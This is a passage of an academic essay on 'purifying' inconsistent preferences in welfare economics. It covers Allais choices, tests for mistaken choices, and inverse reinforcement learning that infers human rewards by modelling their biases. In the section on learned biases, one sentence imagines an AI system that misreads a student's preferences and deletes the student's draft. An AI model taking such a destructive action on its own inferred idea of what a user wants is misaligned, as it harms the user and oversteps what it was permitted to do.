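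Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker designed a method for such cases. They imagine a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical medical gambles. The patient's answers violate expected utility theory, which the economists consider the right standard for decisions under risk. They describe the answers using *cumulative prospect theory*, in which people replace each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*) and give losses extra weight. They then keep the patient's utilities but replace the decision weights with the real probabilities and remove the extra weight on losses.

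The Allais gambles show what this correction does. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, cumulative prospect theory values each gamble at

$$V = w(P_{\ge 1})\,u(1) + w(P_5)\,\big(u(5) - u(1)\big)$$

where *P*<sub>≥1</sub> is the chance of winning at least one million and *P*<sub>5</sub> the chance of winning five million. As before, let *u*(1) be 10 and *u*(5) be 11.5. Suppose the person gives a 99 percent chance a weight of 0.91, an 11 percent chance 0.195 and a 10 percent chance 0.186, while certainty keeps its weight of 1.

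| Gamble | Value with decision weights | Value with real probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1B | 9.38 | 10.05 |
| 2A | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 2B | 2.14 | 1.15 |

The person chooses 1A and 2B, the usual pair. The correction favours 1B and 2B, so the mistake was taking the certain million in 1A. If *u*(5) were 10.8, the person would still choose 1A and 2B, but the correction would favour 1A and 2A, so the mistake would be turning down 2A.

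Infante and colleagues question whether there is an error of reasoning here. The person in Allais's problem knows all the probabilities, and would presumably say "one percent" if asked how likely a one percent chance is. Someone can choose as if they misjudged the probabilities without actually misjudging them. The decision weights might instead reflect an attitude to risk, and Buchak considers some such attitudes rational.

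The physician still has to choose a treatment, and Infante and colleagues accept this method as a way of tidying data. They compare it to a model of unemployment that requires every job seeker to have exactly one home. Researchers using the model must assign one home to people who have two or none, but they don't claim to have discovered where those people really live. A physician could likewise use the corrected utilities without claiming to have found the patient's true preferences.

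### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent has coherent preferences, but the shell distorts the person's choices through inattention, poor calculation and weak self-control. Nobody believes in this agent literally, but the cafeteria director in Thaler and Sunstein's example can use her customers' purified preferences to decide how to arrange the food only if those preferences don't depend on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein assume that error-free reasoning would produce such preferences, but they don't explain how.

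To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control but is otherwise exactly like Joe. Joe takes either the cake or the fruit, whichever is more prominent, and they ask whether SuperReasoner would do the same.

1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it.
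2. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and neither economists nor decision theorists have shown that a correct formula for this exists.
3. Suppose, then, that his reasoning doesn't determine which food is better for him overall.
4. He has the same feelings as Joe, so he is drawn to whichever food is at the front.
5. If he follows this inclination, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning.

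His choices can therefore vary with the display even though he makes no mistakes. A critic might reply that a rational person must have a complete ranking, so SuperReasoner would have to invent one. But the director wants to know what Joe prefers, and an arbitrary ranking invented by an imaginary version of Joe wouldn't tell her that, even if she could find out what it was.

The economist Leonard Savage had a similar experience in real life. When he first saw Allais's problem, he made the usual choices, which violated his own axioms. He then rewrote the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, set aside the tickets that paid the same either way, and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he changed his second choice and concluded that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this,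 but they doubt that it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone who trusted their original second choice more could have revised the first.

Perhaps the inner agent is Kahneman's System 2, which is slow and deliberate, and the shell is System 1, which is fast and automatic. Infante and colleagues reply that System 1 evolved first, and that System 2 may have developed to help with difficult problems, without a complete set of preferences of its own. Their doubt is reasonable, but the order in which the systems evolved doesn't establish what System 2 can do now.

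The SuperReasoner example shows that error-free choices could depend on the frame, not that they often do. The third step is a supposition that would be false of someone who cared far more about health than about cake. But economists who want to correct Joe's choice need to establish that his case is like this. This problem is separate from the difficulty of measuring preferences. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise answers the objection about inner rational agents separately from the objection that reconstructing people's preferences is not feasible.

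### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman denied that purification needs an inner agent. He described a Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. An observer can conclude from these ordinary facts about Joe's attitudes that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and therefore that he would prefer the fruit.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's (2016) rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, adds some detail to Joe's story. Joe also values small pleasures, and thinks people should sometimes be spontaneous instead of sticking to their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror and isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. In the cafeteria he weighs the same concerns differently and wants it. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. The observer could ask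 Joe which occasion better represents his true self, but his answer may depend on where he is when he gives it.

Sunstein's test has the same problem. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins gives the example of Thomas, whose doctor emphasises the benefits of an operation. Thomas agrees to it and believes he has decided well. Shortly before the operation, he reads a website that frames the decision the opposite way and wishes he had refused. Whether the doctor's nudge made him better off, as judged by himself, depends on when we ask him.

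Hausman's argument still works for some people. The rejoinder shows only that Joe's regret at the mirror isn't enough evidence of a stable judgement; he may still have one. Suppose he says he shouldn't have the cake even while he is hungry and reaching for it. His judgement is the same in the cafeteria as at the mirror, and only his behaviour changes. An observer could report this judgement without favouring one moment over another, but to act on it, the observer must still decide that it should prevail over Joe's appetite.

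Hausman also proposed identifying people's preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply by pointing to the preference reversals that Oliver discussed, where neither choosing between bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased method.

### Coherence without an inner agent

Defenders of purification can avoid claims about how people reason by saying that people are rational if their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they acquired them. Joe's purified preferences are then those of a coherent person who resembles him as closely as possible. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy and believes he must choose the fruit to do so, but intends to choose the cake. If he intended to choose the fruit instead, his attitudes would fit together. An economist can work this out without assuming that there is a rational agent inside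 Joe.

This answers the objection that purification rests on bad psychology. But Joe would also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Either way he changes one intention, and which food he should choose depends on which one he changes. If most of his other plans depended on his health, giving up that intention would cause further conflicts, so changing the other one would be the smaller change overall. Someone less committed to health might have no such plans.

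Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, has an example in which coherence gives even less guidance. A person is choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

The person compares two flats at a time and prefers whichever is better in more respects. D is larger than C and has a shorter commute. E is larger than D and closer to nature. C has a shorter commute than E and is closer to nature. The preferences therefore form a cycle:

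$$C \succ E \succ D \succ C$$

Reversing any one of these three preferences produces a coherent ranking. Reversing the preference for D over C puts flat C first, reversing E over D puts D first, and reversing C over E puts E first. The three changes are equally small, so each flat comes first in one of the nearest coherent rankings.

Thoma grants for the sake of argument that rational people must have precise and consistent preferences. Economists commit what she calls the precision fallacy when they conclude that a person who lacks such preferences still has a precise, measurable level of welfare. Even if rationality requires the flat-hunter to settle on a ranking, it may not determine which one.

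A defender could treat purified preferences as evidence of what is good for people and use other evidence to break ties. Since health is generally good for people, this would favour changing Joe's intention to eat the cake. The economist would then be relying on a general view of what makes lives go well, which Joe may not share, so the answer would no longer come only from his own attitudes, though the rule seems sensible and most people would probably accept it. For the flats, it is hard to think of any general truth about welfare that would break the tie.

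### Finding the source of an effect

Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists can keep the idea of true preferences despite the critique of the inner rational agent. On this view, they should establish the source of each context-dependent choice, because the source determines whether they may correct it. Knowing the source can sometimes support a definite conclusion about the person's welfare.

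This works well for simple cases. If a pillar hid the fruit and Joe bought the cake thinking it was the only dessert, his choice reflects missing information, and moving the fruit into view corrects the error. If he saw both foods and his values favoured neither, the display broke a tie and there is nothing to correct.

Now suppose that putting the cake at the front makes Joe think more about taste and less about health. An economist could establish this and still not know whether Joe now pays too much attention to taste or used to pay too little. Infante and colleagues point out that psychologists can explain the effect by describing how the display changes his attention. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to that explanation. Knowing the source of the effect therefore helps more when the display misled Joe about the facts than when it changed how much they mattered to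 him.

A weaker form of consumer sovereignty would defer to people's choices only if they knew about every part of the frame that influenced them. Joe's choice of cake would not qualify if he didn't know that the display affected him. The cafeteria could then tell him and let him choose again, without guessing his true preference.

But awareness isn't enough. The smoker may know that seeing friends smoke triggers the craving and still wish it didn't. We could also require people to accept the influence, but as with Maurice's worry about cowardice, this lets a considered judgement overrule an inclination. That requirement would also be hard to apply to people who accept the influence on some days and resent it on others.

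### The values behind preferences

Thoma considers another way to make sense of purified preferences. Following the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that people have an underlying set of desires, commitments and other motives, and that their preferences ideally reflect what the whole set supports. If Joe's set supports the fruit, preferring the cake is a mistake by his own standards, even if he has never formed a preference for the fruit. This explains why correcting him could serve his interests and not just make him more consistent.

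But the underlying values may be too vague to settle a choice. Thoma imagines a series of flats that differ only in their fixtures, from obviously tacky to obviously tasteful. Each differs so little from the next that someone who simply wants a tasteful flat would be indifferent between the two. The same person would clearly prefer the last flat to the first, which is incompatible with transitivity if they are indifferent at every step. To satisfy transitivity, they must strictly prefer at least one flat to the one before it, but the desire for a tasteful flat doesn't determine which.

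People can have precise desires without having settled how much each matters relative to the others. Someone choosing between flats may know exactly how much space and how short a commute each offers, but have no settled view of how many extra minutes on the train a larger bedroom is worth. The choices in Allais's example can be similar. People can make them consistent by becoming more cautious in the second choice or less cautious in the first, and Thoma suspects there is often no psychological fact about which change better reflects their attitude to risk.

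She doesn't claim that all inconsistencies arise this way. If someone's values clearly favour the fruit, purification can still identify a mistake. But if those values leave the question open, economists can't derive a single answer from them, and must either leave some options unranked or openly adopt a more objective standard of welfare. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the person has no precise preference to measure until they settle the matter.

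### Hidden assumptions about what is good for people

Economists who do give a single answer may be relying on their own views without noticing. Kolmar (2026) argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* that this is unavoidable. Revealed-preference economists claim to infer welfare from behaviour without assuming what people should value. Kolmar identifies five points at which behaviour leaves welfare undetermined, including how to divide up the alternatives, which preferences to consider, what rule people use to choose, and how preferences relate to experience. People's lack of experience with new options makes the problem worse.

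Kolmar argues that filling these gaps requires commitments about what people ought to care about, so a theory cannot be both neutral about values and definite enough to rank people's options by welfare. Economists present their theory as subjectivist, meaning that a person's good depends on that person's own attitudes. Kolmar concludes, in what he calls the "collapse thesis", that every usable version contains objectivist assumptions, meaning claims about what is good for people whatever their attitudes.

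Maurice's holidays and the Allais gambles support much of this argument. Economists needed a judgement about cowardice to decide how many options Maurice had, and a judgement about risk to decide which Allais choice to correct. But some assumptions that go beyond behaviour are still about the person's attitudes. An economist who assumes that a household wants the cheaper energy tariff can ask, and can drop the assumption if the household says it chose the more expensive supplier out of loyalty. The assumption would be objectivist only if the economist kept it despite that answer.

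It is harder to defer to Joe in this way. If he asks for fruit at the mirror and cake at the counter, the economist cannot follow both answers when deciding what to put at the front.

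## Tests of whether a choice was a mistake

An economist who can't tell whether Joe wants fruit or cake could show him that his answers conflict and ask which one he would like to change. Experimenters have done this with gambles for half a century. More recently, economists have devised tests that don't rely on the person to say which choice was wrong. If any of these tests worked, economists could use evidence instead of their own judgement to decide which choices to correct.

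### What people say about their own choices

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's gambles. Each participant made two hypothetical choices. Those who had broken the independence axiom then read Savage's case for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When the participants chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern.

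The sample was small and no money was at stake, but economists later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. The number who broke the axiom barely changed after they read an argument, from 60 to 61, but 32 of the original 60 switched to obeying it and 33 of the other 87 switched to breaking it. An experimenter who offered only Savage's argument would have concluded that more than half of the violations were mistakes, while one who offered only Allais's would have concluded that more than a third of the consistent choices were mistakes.

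To avoid relying on an experimenter's arguments, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people choose their own standard first. Their experiment had 110 participants, mainly students, and three parts:

1. Participants saw general rules, drawn as patterns of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their payment.
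2. They made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules when facing them.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change the lotteries, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck count breaking a rule as a mistake if the person would no longer break it after understanding what the rule and the choices imply. They tested six axioms, including transitivity and independence, and participants selected them about 85 percent of the time. But wanting a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke the axioms they had selected 30 percent of the time and the others 24 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

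Participants may have selected the axioms only because an experimenter presented them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered each axiom in reverse. Reversed transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants selected these rules only about 10 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way:

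| Rule in the conflict | Changed lotteries to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Independence from irrelevant alternatives | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Independence | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| All reversed axioms | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

People whose lottery choices broke an axiom changed those choices far more often than they dropped the axiom, while people who broke a reversed axiom more often dropped the rule. Pressure to please the experimenter doesn't easily explain this, because the experimenter presented both kinds of rule in the same format.

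The evidence is much weaker for the independence axiom, the one at issue in Allais's gambles. When Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a simpler version online with 500 people, participants changed their lotteries in 31 percent of conflicts with independence and in 31 percent of conflicts with its reverse. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries about twice as often as they dropped independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If careful thought led people to accept the axiom, we would expect the opposite.

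Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people revised their lottery choices to fit an axiom more often than to fit its reverse only for transitivity and independence from irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for independence from irrelevant alternatives, though the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other axioms may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. People may also have recognised the violation and not minded it, and an unrevised choice is consistent with both explanations.

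A revised choice is easier to interpret, but only if we assume that second thoughts are better than first ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck defend this assumption by arguing that people know more by then, having seen the rule and their choices side by side. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) make a similar assumption in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, where they show people inconsistencies between their own investment choices and treat the revised choices as a better measure of what should count. This is reasonable if people had overlooked the inconsistency, but less so for Joe, who may already know that he wants fruit at the mirror and cake at the counter.

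### Improvable choices

A more ambitious approach looks for signs of error that people may not recognise themselves. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, call a choice *improvable* if a planner acting on the person's behalf would have chosen differently. The planner has the same information as the person, knows exactly what the person ultimately cares about, and always finds the best option. Improvable choices include all mistakes, but also some choices that aren't mistakes. For example, the shopper who signed the first acceptable phone contract to save an hour may have decided well, even though the planner would have found a cheaper one.

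Economists use tests for improvable choices to construct a *welfare-relevant domain*, the choices they still treat as evidence of what a person values after removing suspected mistakes. Failing a test can justify removing a choice, but passing doesn't prove the choice is sound, since it may have another kind of fault. Bernheim and colleagues therefore worry less about failing to remove bad choices, which another test may identify, than about removing good ones.

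Their account of what can go wrong starts from a person choosing an action *x* from a set of options *X*. Let *F*(*y* | *x*, *I*) describe how likely each consequence *y* is, given the action and the person's information *I*, and let *u* be the value the person places on facing those prospects. The best choice solves

$$\max_{x \in X}\; u\big(F(\cdot \mid x, I)\big)$$

A person can fail to solve this problem in three ways:

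- *Characterisation failure* is a misunderstanding of the problem. The person believes that the options are *Z* instead of *X*, or that *G* describes their consequences instead of *F*. Joe fails in this way if a pillar hides the fruit.
- *Judgement failure* is the pursuit of the wrong objective, *v* instead of *u*.
- *Optimisation failure* is an inability to find or choose the best option despite understanding the problem and having the right objective. The person might, for example, consider only a few of the options.

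### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues tested three ways of detecting improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was always one dollar more or one dollar less than the gamble paid on average. Against a 50 percent chance of $30, for example, it was $16 or $14. Someone who cared only about average winnings would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. Economists call this *small-stakes risk aversion*.

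Other tasks multiplied both chances of winning by 0.2, so that people chose between a 20 percent chance of $14 and a 10 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this should make no difference. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who prefers the sure $14 must have

$$u(14) > 0.5\,u(30), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad 0.2\,u(14) > 0.1\,u(30)$$

People chose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down tasks. This is the *common ratio effect*, and like the Allais choices, it violates the independence axiom.

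The first test, *characterisation assessment*, checks whether people understand the task. Before each choice, participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and the amount it paid. They made errors in 11 percent of the tables for lotteries.

In the second test, *decision confidence*, people rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. If an economist treats every choice rated below 50 as improvable, this test also removes 11 percent of choices.

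In the third test, *pattern matching*, people do similar tasks without any risk. Every ticket in a bag pays the same amount, but participants have to calculate it from a formula such as 0.5 × $30. Choosing $14 over this $15 is an error. If errors in these tasks resemble people's choices between lotteries, the economist concludes that the lottery choices are errors too.

| Choices | Took the safer option | Common ratio effect, in percentage points |
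|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, table correct | 75% | 15 |
| Lotteries, table incorrect | 67% | 8 |
| Lotteries, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 |
| Lotteries, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Riskless tasks | 64% | 14 |

The last three rows come from people who filled in their tables only after making all their choices, so the tables could not influence those choices. In the riskless tasks, "safer" means the option that matches the sure amount in the corresponding lottery.

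Both patterns get slightly stronger when the misunderstood choices are removed, so the first test gives no reason to call either pattern a mistake. The confidence test would suggest that taking the gamble is the mistake, not avoiding it. Pattern matching suggests that avoiding the gamble is the mistake, because people make much the same choices when there is no risk to avoid. Depending on the test, an economist could therefore argue for respecting people's caution, encouraging it or correcting it.

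The tests might disagree because they detect different errors, so Bernheim and colleagues examined how well each one works. They started with characterisation assessment in the riskless tasks, where they knew the right answers. People who had just filled in the table correctly chose the larger payment 97 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who had made an error. The test is informative, but it missed about a quarter of the wrong choices.

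Some people may have calculated both payments correctly, doubted their arithmetic and picked the option that needed no calculation. Such problems are more likely with lotteries, so the test probably misses more errors there. Asking more questions wouldn't easily fix this, because someone who doesn't care about a lottery's average payment might calculate it wrongly, and the test would then count that as a misunderstanding even though it didn't affect the choice.

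### What low confidence means

The confidence test assumes that people who report low confidence think they may have chosen badly. In a follow-up experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate eight possible reasons for their lack of confidence. Four of the reasons suggested a possible error, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a doubtful shortcut. The other four, which included being nearly indifferent and not knowing what the chosen option would pay, did not.

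For lotteries, a reason that suggested an error received the top rating in 22 percent of cases, and a reason that did not suggest one received it in 87 percent (the figures total more than 100 because of ties). In half of all cases, the top reason was uncertainty about what the chosen option would pay. This would explain why confident people appear cautious, since someone who takes a sure $14 knows exactly what they will get.

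The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who have used confidence ratings in their own research, dispute this interpretation. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), they point out that "I can't be sure what I'll get" could be a remark about the payment, or it could mean that the uncertain payment makes it hard to know which option to prefer.

Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and asked those who gave this reason what they had meant. In 74 percent of the cases where it was the top reason, they chose the second meaning. Enke and Graeber also examined 948 lottery problems from an earlier dataset in which people faced each choice five times. People contradicted themselves more often when a lottery's payments varied more, which suggests that risk makes choices harder.

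One of Bernheim and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with this account. They estimate that the unknown payment was the main reason people were unsure in 50 percent of the cases where they took the gamble, but in only 26 percent of the cases where they took the sure amount. If the gamble merely made the comparison hard, the two percentages should be similar. Each explanation may apply to some people, but a two-option follow-up question can't show how many.

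The two teams disagree less about how to identify mistakes than this dispute suggests. Enke and Graeber say that researchers have not proposed low confidence as a general test for mistakes, and that confident people are often wrong. In earlier work with Ryan Oprea, they concluded that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake, but confidence was only one of four kinds of evidence they used. Enke and Graeber now think the word "mistake" can be unhelpful, because people who are unsure of their own preferences may be responding sensibly to imperfect information about themselves.

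Enke and Graeber also object that nobody has established whether small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect are mistakes, so a correlation between these patterns and confidence can't show whether confidence can be used to detect mistakes. This objection to the correlation is fair, but it doesn't affect the evidence about people's reasons.

### Riskless tasks that look like gambles

Pattern matching has had a larger influence on the debate about risk because of *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024). Oprea set out to explain choices that economists usually attribute to people's attitudes to risk. In an example from the research blog Data Colada, people will pay more than $1 for a 1 percent chance of winning $100. Suppose a person instead receives 1 percent of $100 for certain. This is worth exactly $1, so anyone who values it more highly has made an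 error.

Oprea found that people made such errors in riskless tasks, often to the same degree as in lotteries, and that those who made them in one kind of task tended to make them in the other. He inferred that much of the behaviour comes from the difficulty of valuing a payment split into parts. In his view, theories of risk preference designed to explain the anomalies are "unlikely to contain much normative content", and economists should not use them to judge welfare or design policy.

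If Oprea is right, much apparent caution and daring would fall outside the welfare-relevant domain. But Bernheim and colleagues suggest instead that people may mistake the riskless task for a lottery, because it has to look like one for the comparison to work. People who make this mistake will apply their ordinary attitude to risk and get the riskless task wrong, without having made any error in the lottery.

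Participants filled in tables before choosing. In 12 percent of the riskless tasks, they wrongly wrote that an option's payment depended on which ticket came up. In those tasks, they took the "safer" option 71 percent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 percentage points. In the other riskless tasks, the figures were 53 percent and 4 points, close to what we would expect if people chose the larger payment.

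A defender of pattern matching could object that the formulas in these tasks made the calculations too easy and removed the difficulty Oprea was studying. Bernheim and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 1,200 people and a format like Oprea's. In the first block of tasks, people took the "safer" riskless option 60 percent of the time, or 53 percent when reminded that there was no risk. Those who were reminded still chose the smaller payment in 27 percent of the tasks, but their errors no longer looked like risk aversion. In lotteries, people remained as cautious as ever, with or without the reminders.

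Other researchers who reanalysed Oprea's data also found that the patterns in riskless tasks came mostly from people who had failed comprehension questions. Oprea replied that those people may be inattentive and take shortcuts in every task. But in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, people who had answered every question correctly were slightly more cautious in lotteries than the others, which we would not expect if caution were a careless shortcut. Oprea also argued that feedback after a wrong answer would have cleared up the confusion, but in the main experiment wrong answers predicted later confusion despite the feedback.

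Oprea also found that the correlation between people's errors in riskless tasks and their lottery choices was about as strong among those who had made no errors in training, which confusion about the task doesn't so easily explain. Bernheim and colleagues found a weaker link in their own data. The correlation between choosing the larger payment in a riskless task and choosing the higher average payment in the matching lottery was 0.15, and it fell to 0.08 when people filled in the tables first.

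Bernheim and colleagues list six explanations for why choices in the two kinds of task might match. Three of them, such as using the same faulty shortcut in both, would mean the lottery choices could be improved. Their data favour the other three, in which people mistake the riskless task for a gamble, knowingly treat it as one to avoid the arithmetic, or distrust their own calculations. Their case against the inference is persuasive for the two patterns they studied, but it doesn't establish that people's caution is sound, because characterisation assessment misses some errors.

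### Pursuing the wrong objective

All of these tests look for misunderstandings or poor reasoning. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove a judgement failure, in which someone understands the options and chooses the best one by their own criteria, but should have used different criteria. Their example is the claim that people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. A researcher could support this by showing that drinkers care about their health but don't think about it when they buy soda, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't realise how illness would affect their lives. Each of these is a characterisation failure rather than a judgement failure. If someone knows all the facts and still thinks the soda is worth it, repeating the facts won't prove them wrong.

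The smoker could be in the same position. Suppose the smoker knows the risks of cigarettes, understands what the course offers and would complete any table correctly. These tests would then give the shopping system no reason to discard either the choice to light up or the choice to pay for the course. Both would stay in the welfare-relevant domain and still conflict. Calling one of them a judgement failure would require knowing which objective is really the smoker's, and the definition of an improvable choice assumes that the planner already knows this.

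Part of the disagreement about confidence rests on the same assumption. Enke and Graeber describe someone who doesn't know how risk-averse they are but chooses as well as anyone could given that uncertainty. They argue that a planner with the same information could do no better. Bernheim and colleagues' planner could, because it knows the person's objectives even when the person doesn't. Whether the choice can be improved therefore depends on how much knowledge economists give the planner in their definition. If the person has no settled attitude to risk, as Thoma suspects is often the case, there is nothing more for the planner to know.

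Even a proven misunderstanding doesn't by itself show that a choice should be discarded, because the person may have picked the right option by luck. Bernheim and colleagues would discard the choice anyway, because it is an unreliable guide for anyone trying to serve the person's objectives. They also appeal to classical liberalism when they ask for strong proof before a government overrules what people freely choose. These are normative judgements about how to treat people, but they are widely shared. For example, hardly anyone would say that a person's choice showed what they wanted if they had misread the ticket.

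Someone who always plays their late mother's birthday in the lottery may wrongly believe that those numbers come up more often. A test could expose the false belief. But if the player would rather keep the numbers and hear no more about probability, people who agree that the belief is false could still disagree about whether the choice was a mistake.

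## Inverse reinforcement learning with assumed or learned biases

Economists define an improvable choice by imagining a helper who already knows what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what the person wants, so programmers who use it have to make assumptions about the person's mistakes. Some write a particular bias into the planner. Others try to learn the planner from data, or hold the rewards fixed and infer the biases. Each method has a step where the programmer decides which of the person's choices should count as evidence of what they want.

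### Writing a bias into the planner

Evans and colleagues built a planner with hyperbolic discounting and tested it on simulated people who walk through a grid of streets to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, which leads past a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar tastes but takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice is *naive*, meaning that she expects to weigh the two meals later just as she does now. Beth is *sophisticated*, meaning that she correctly predicts she would give in at the shop door.

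Both choose by the Boltzmann formula, using an expected utility that depends on how far off each reward is:

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',\,d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here *U*(*s*, *a*) is the utility of action *a* in state *s*, *d* is the number of steps until the agent takes that action, and *k* is the strength of the discounting. Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict *a′*, their next action. Alice assumes she will choose it as if it were still *d* + 1 steps away. Beth assumes she will choose it with a delay of 0, which is right because every action is immediate when she takes it.

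Evans and colleagues made some meals tempting by giving each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later. Suppose that *k* is 1, that the doughnut shop's utilities are 10 and then −8, and that the cafe's are 4 and then 4. Alice starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the cafe.

| Alice's position | Value of doughnuts | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps from the doughnut shop | 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90 | 4/6 + 4/7 = 1.24 |
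| One step from the doughnut shop | 10/2 − 8/3 = 2.33 | 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.80 |
| No discounting | 10 − 8 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

Alice sets out for the cafe but changes her mind near the doughnut shop. To explain her behaviour from the walk alone, the algorithm begins with equal probabilities across a range of utilities, discount rates, noise levels and beliefs, then updates them by Bayes' rule. Two explanations remain likely. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the cafe more than doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

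The algorithm also allows for false beliefs. Beth might have taken the long route to reach a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed, in which case she may like noodles best. Nearly everyone would call that walk a mistake, whatever they thought of noodles, so correcting for a false belief requires little normative judgement, whereas correcting for temptation requires more.

In the main test, an agent goes out three times, eating doughnuts twice and reaching the cafe once by the long route. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without discounting infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 figure rises if the modeller's prior makes high noise less likely.

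Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 percent, give or take 7 points, thought the agent preferred the cafe, so the majority could be due to chance. In another experiment, 120 people first saw the agent choose the cafe on two earlier days. They then rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. Another 71 people, who had not seen any earlier days, more often mentioned false beliefs or simply liking one of the shops.

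Evans and colleagues make the normative judgement when they treat *U*, the utility without discounting, as what the agent wants. This means counting the discount factor 1/(1 + *kd*) as part of the planner. Another modeller could count it as part of the reward and say that Alice wants whatever is worth most to her at the moment she acts. Both modellers would predict the same walks, but the second would say that Alice got what she wanted when she ate the doughnuts.

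Every discounting agent the algorithm considers has an undiscounted *U* underlying its choices, so no walk could have been evidence against treating *U* as the preference. Agreement with human judges would show only that many people draw the line between bias and preference in the same place. Evans and colleagues seem aware of this, since they list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for later work.

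### Learning the planner from data

Any list of known biases will be incomplete, and assuming the wrong bias can lead a system to infer the wrong preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time, but one who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system that drew the second conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

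Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing one. They used a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. The network is *differentiable*, meaning they could calculate how a small change to the network or the rewards would change the predicted actions. They could then improve the fit in small steps by adjusting the planner, the rewards or both.

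Adjusting both without further assumptions runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still leaves the possibility that the person is pursuing the opposite of their reward function as badly as possible, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The programmer knows what the person was after in some of the tasks, trains the planner on those, and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
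- **The person is nearly optimal.** The programmer first trains the network to imitate simulated agents that plan perfectly, infers rewards with it, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

They tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The scores below are the percentage of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred reward function. All four columns use the same kind of network.

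| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, nearly optimal |
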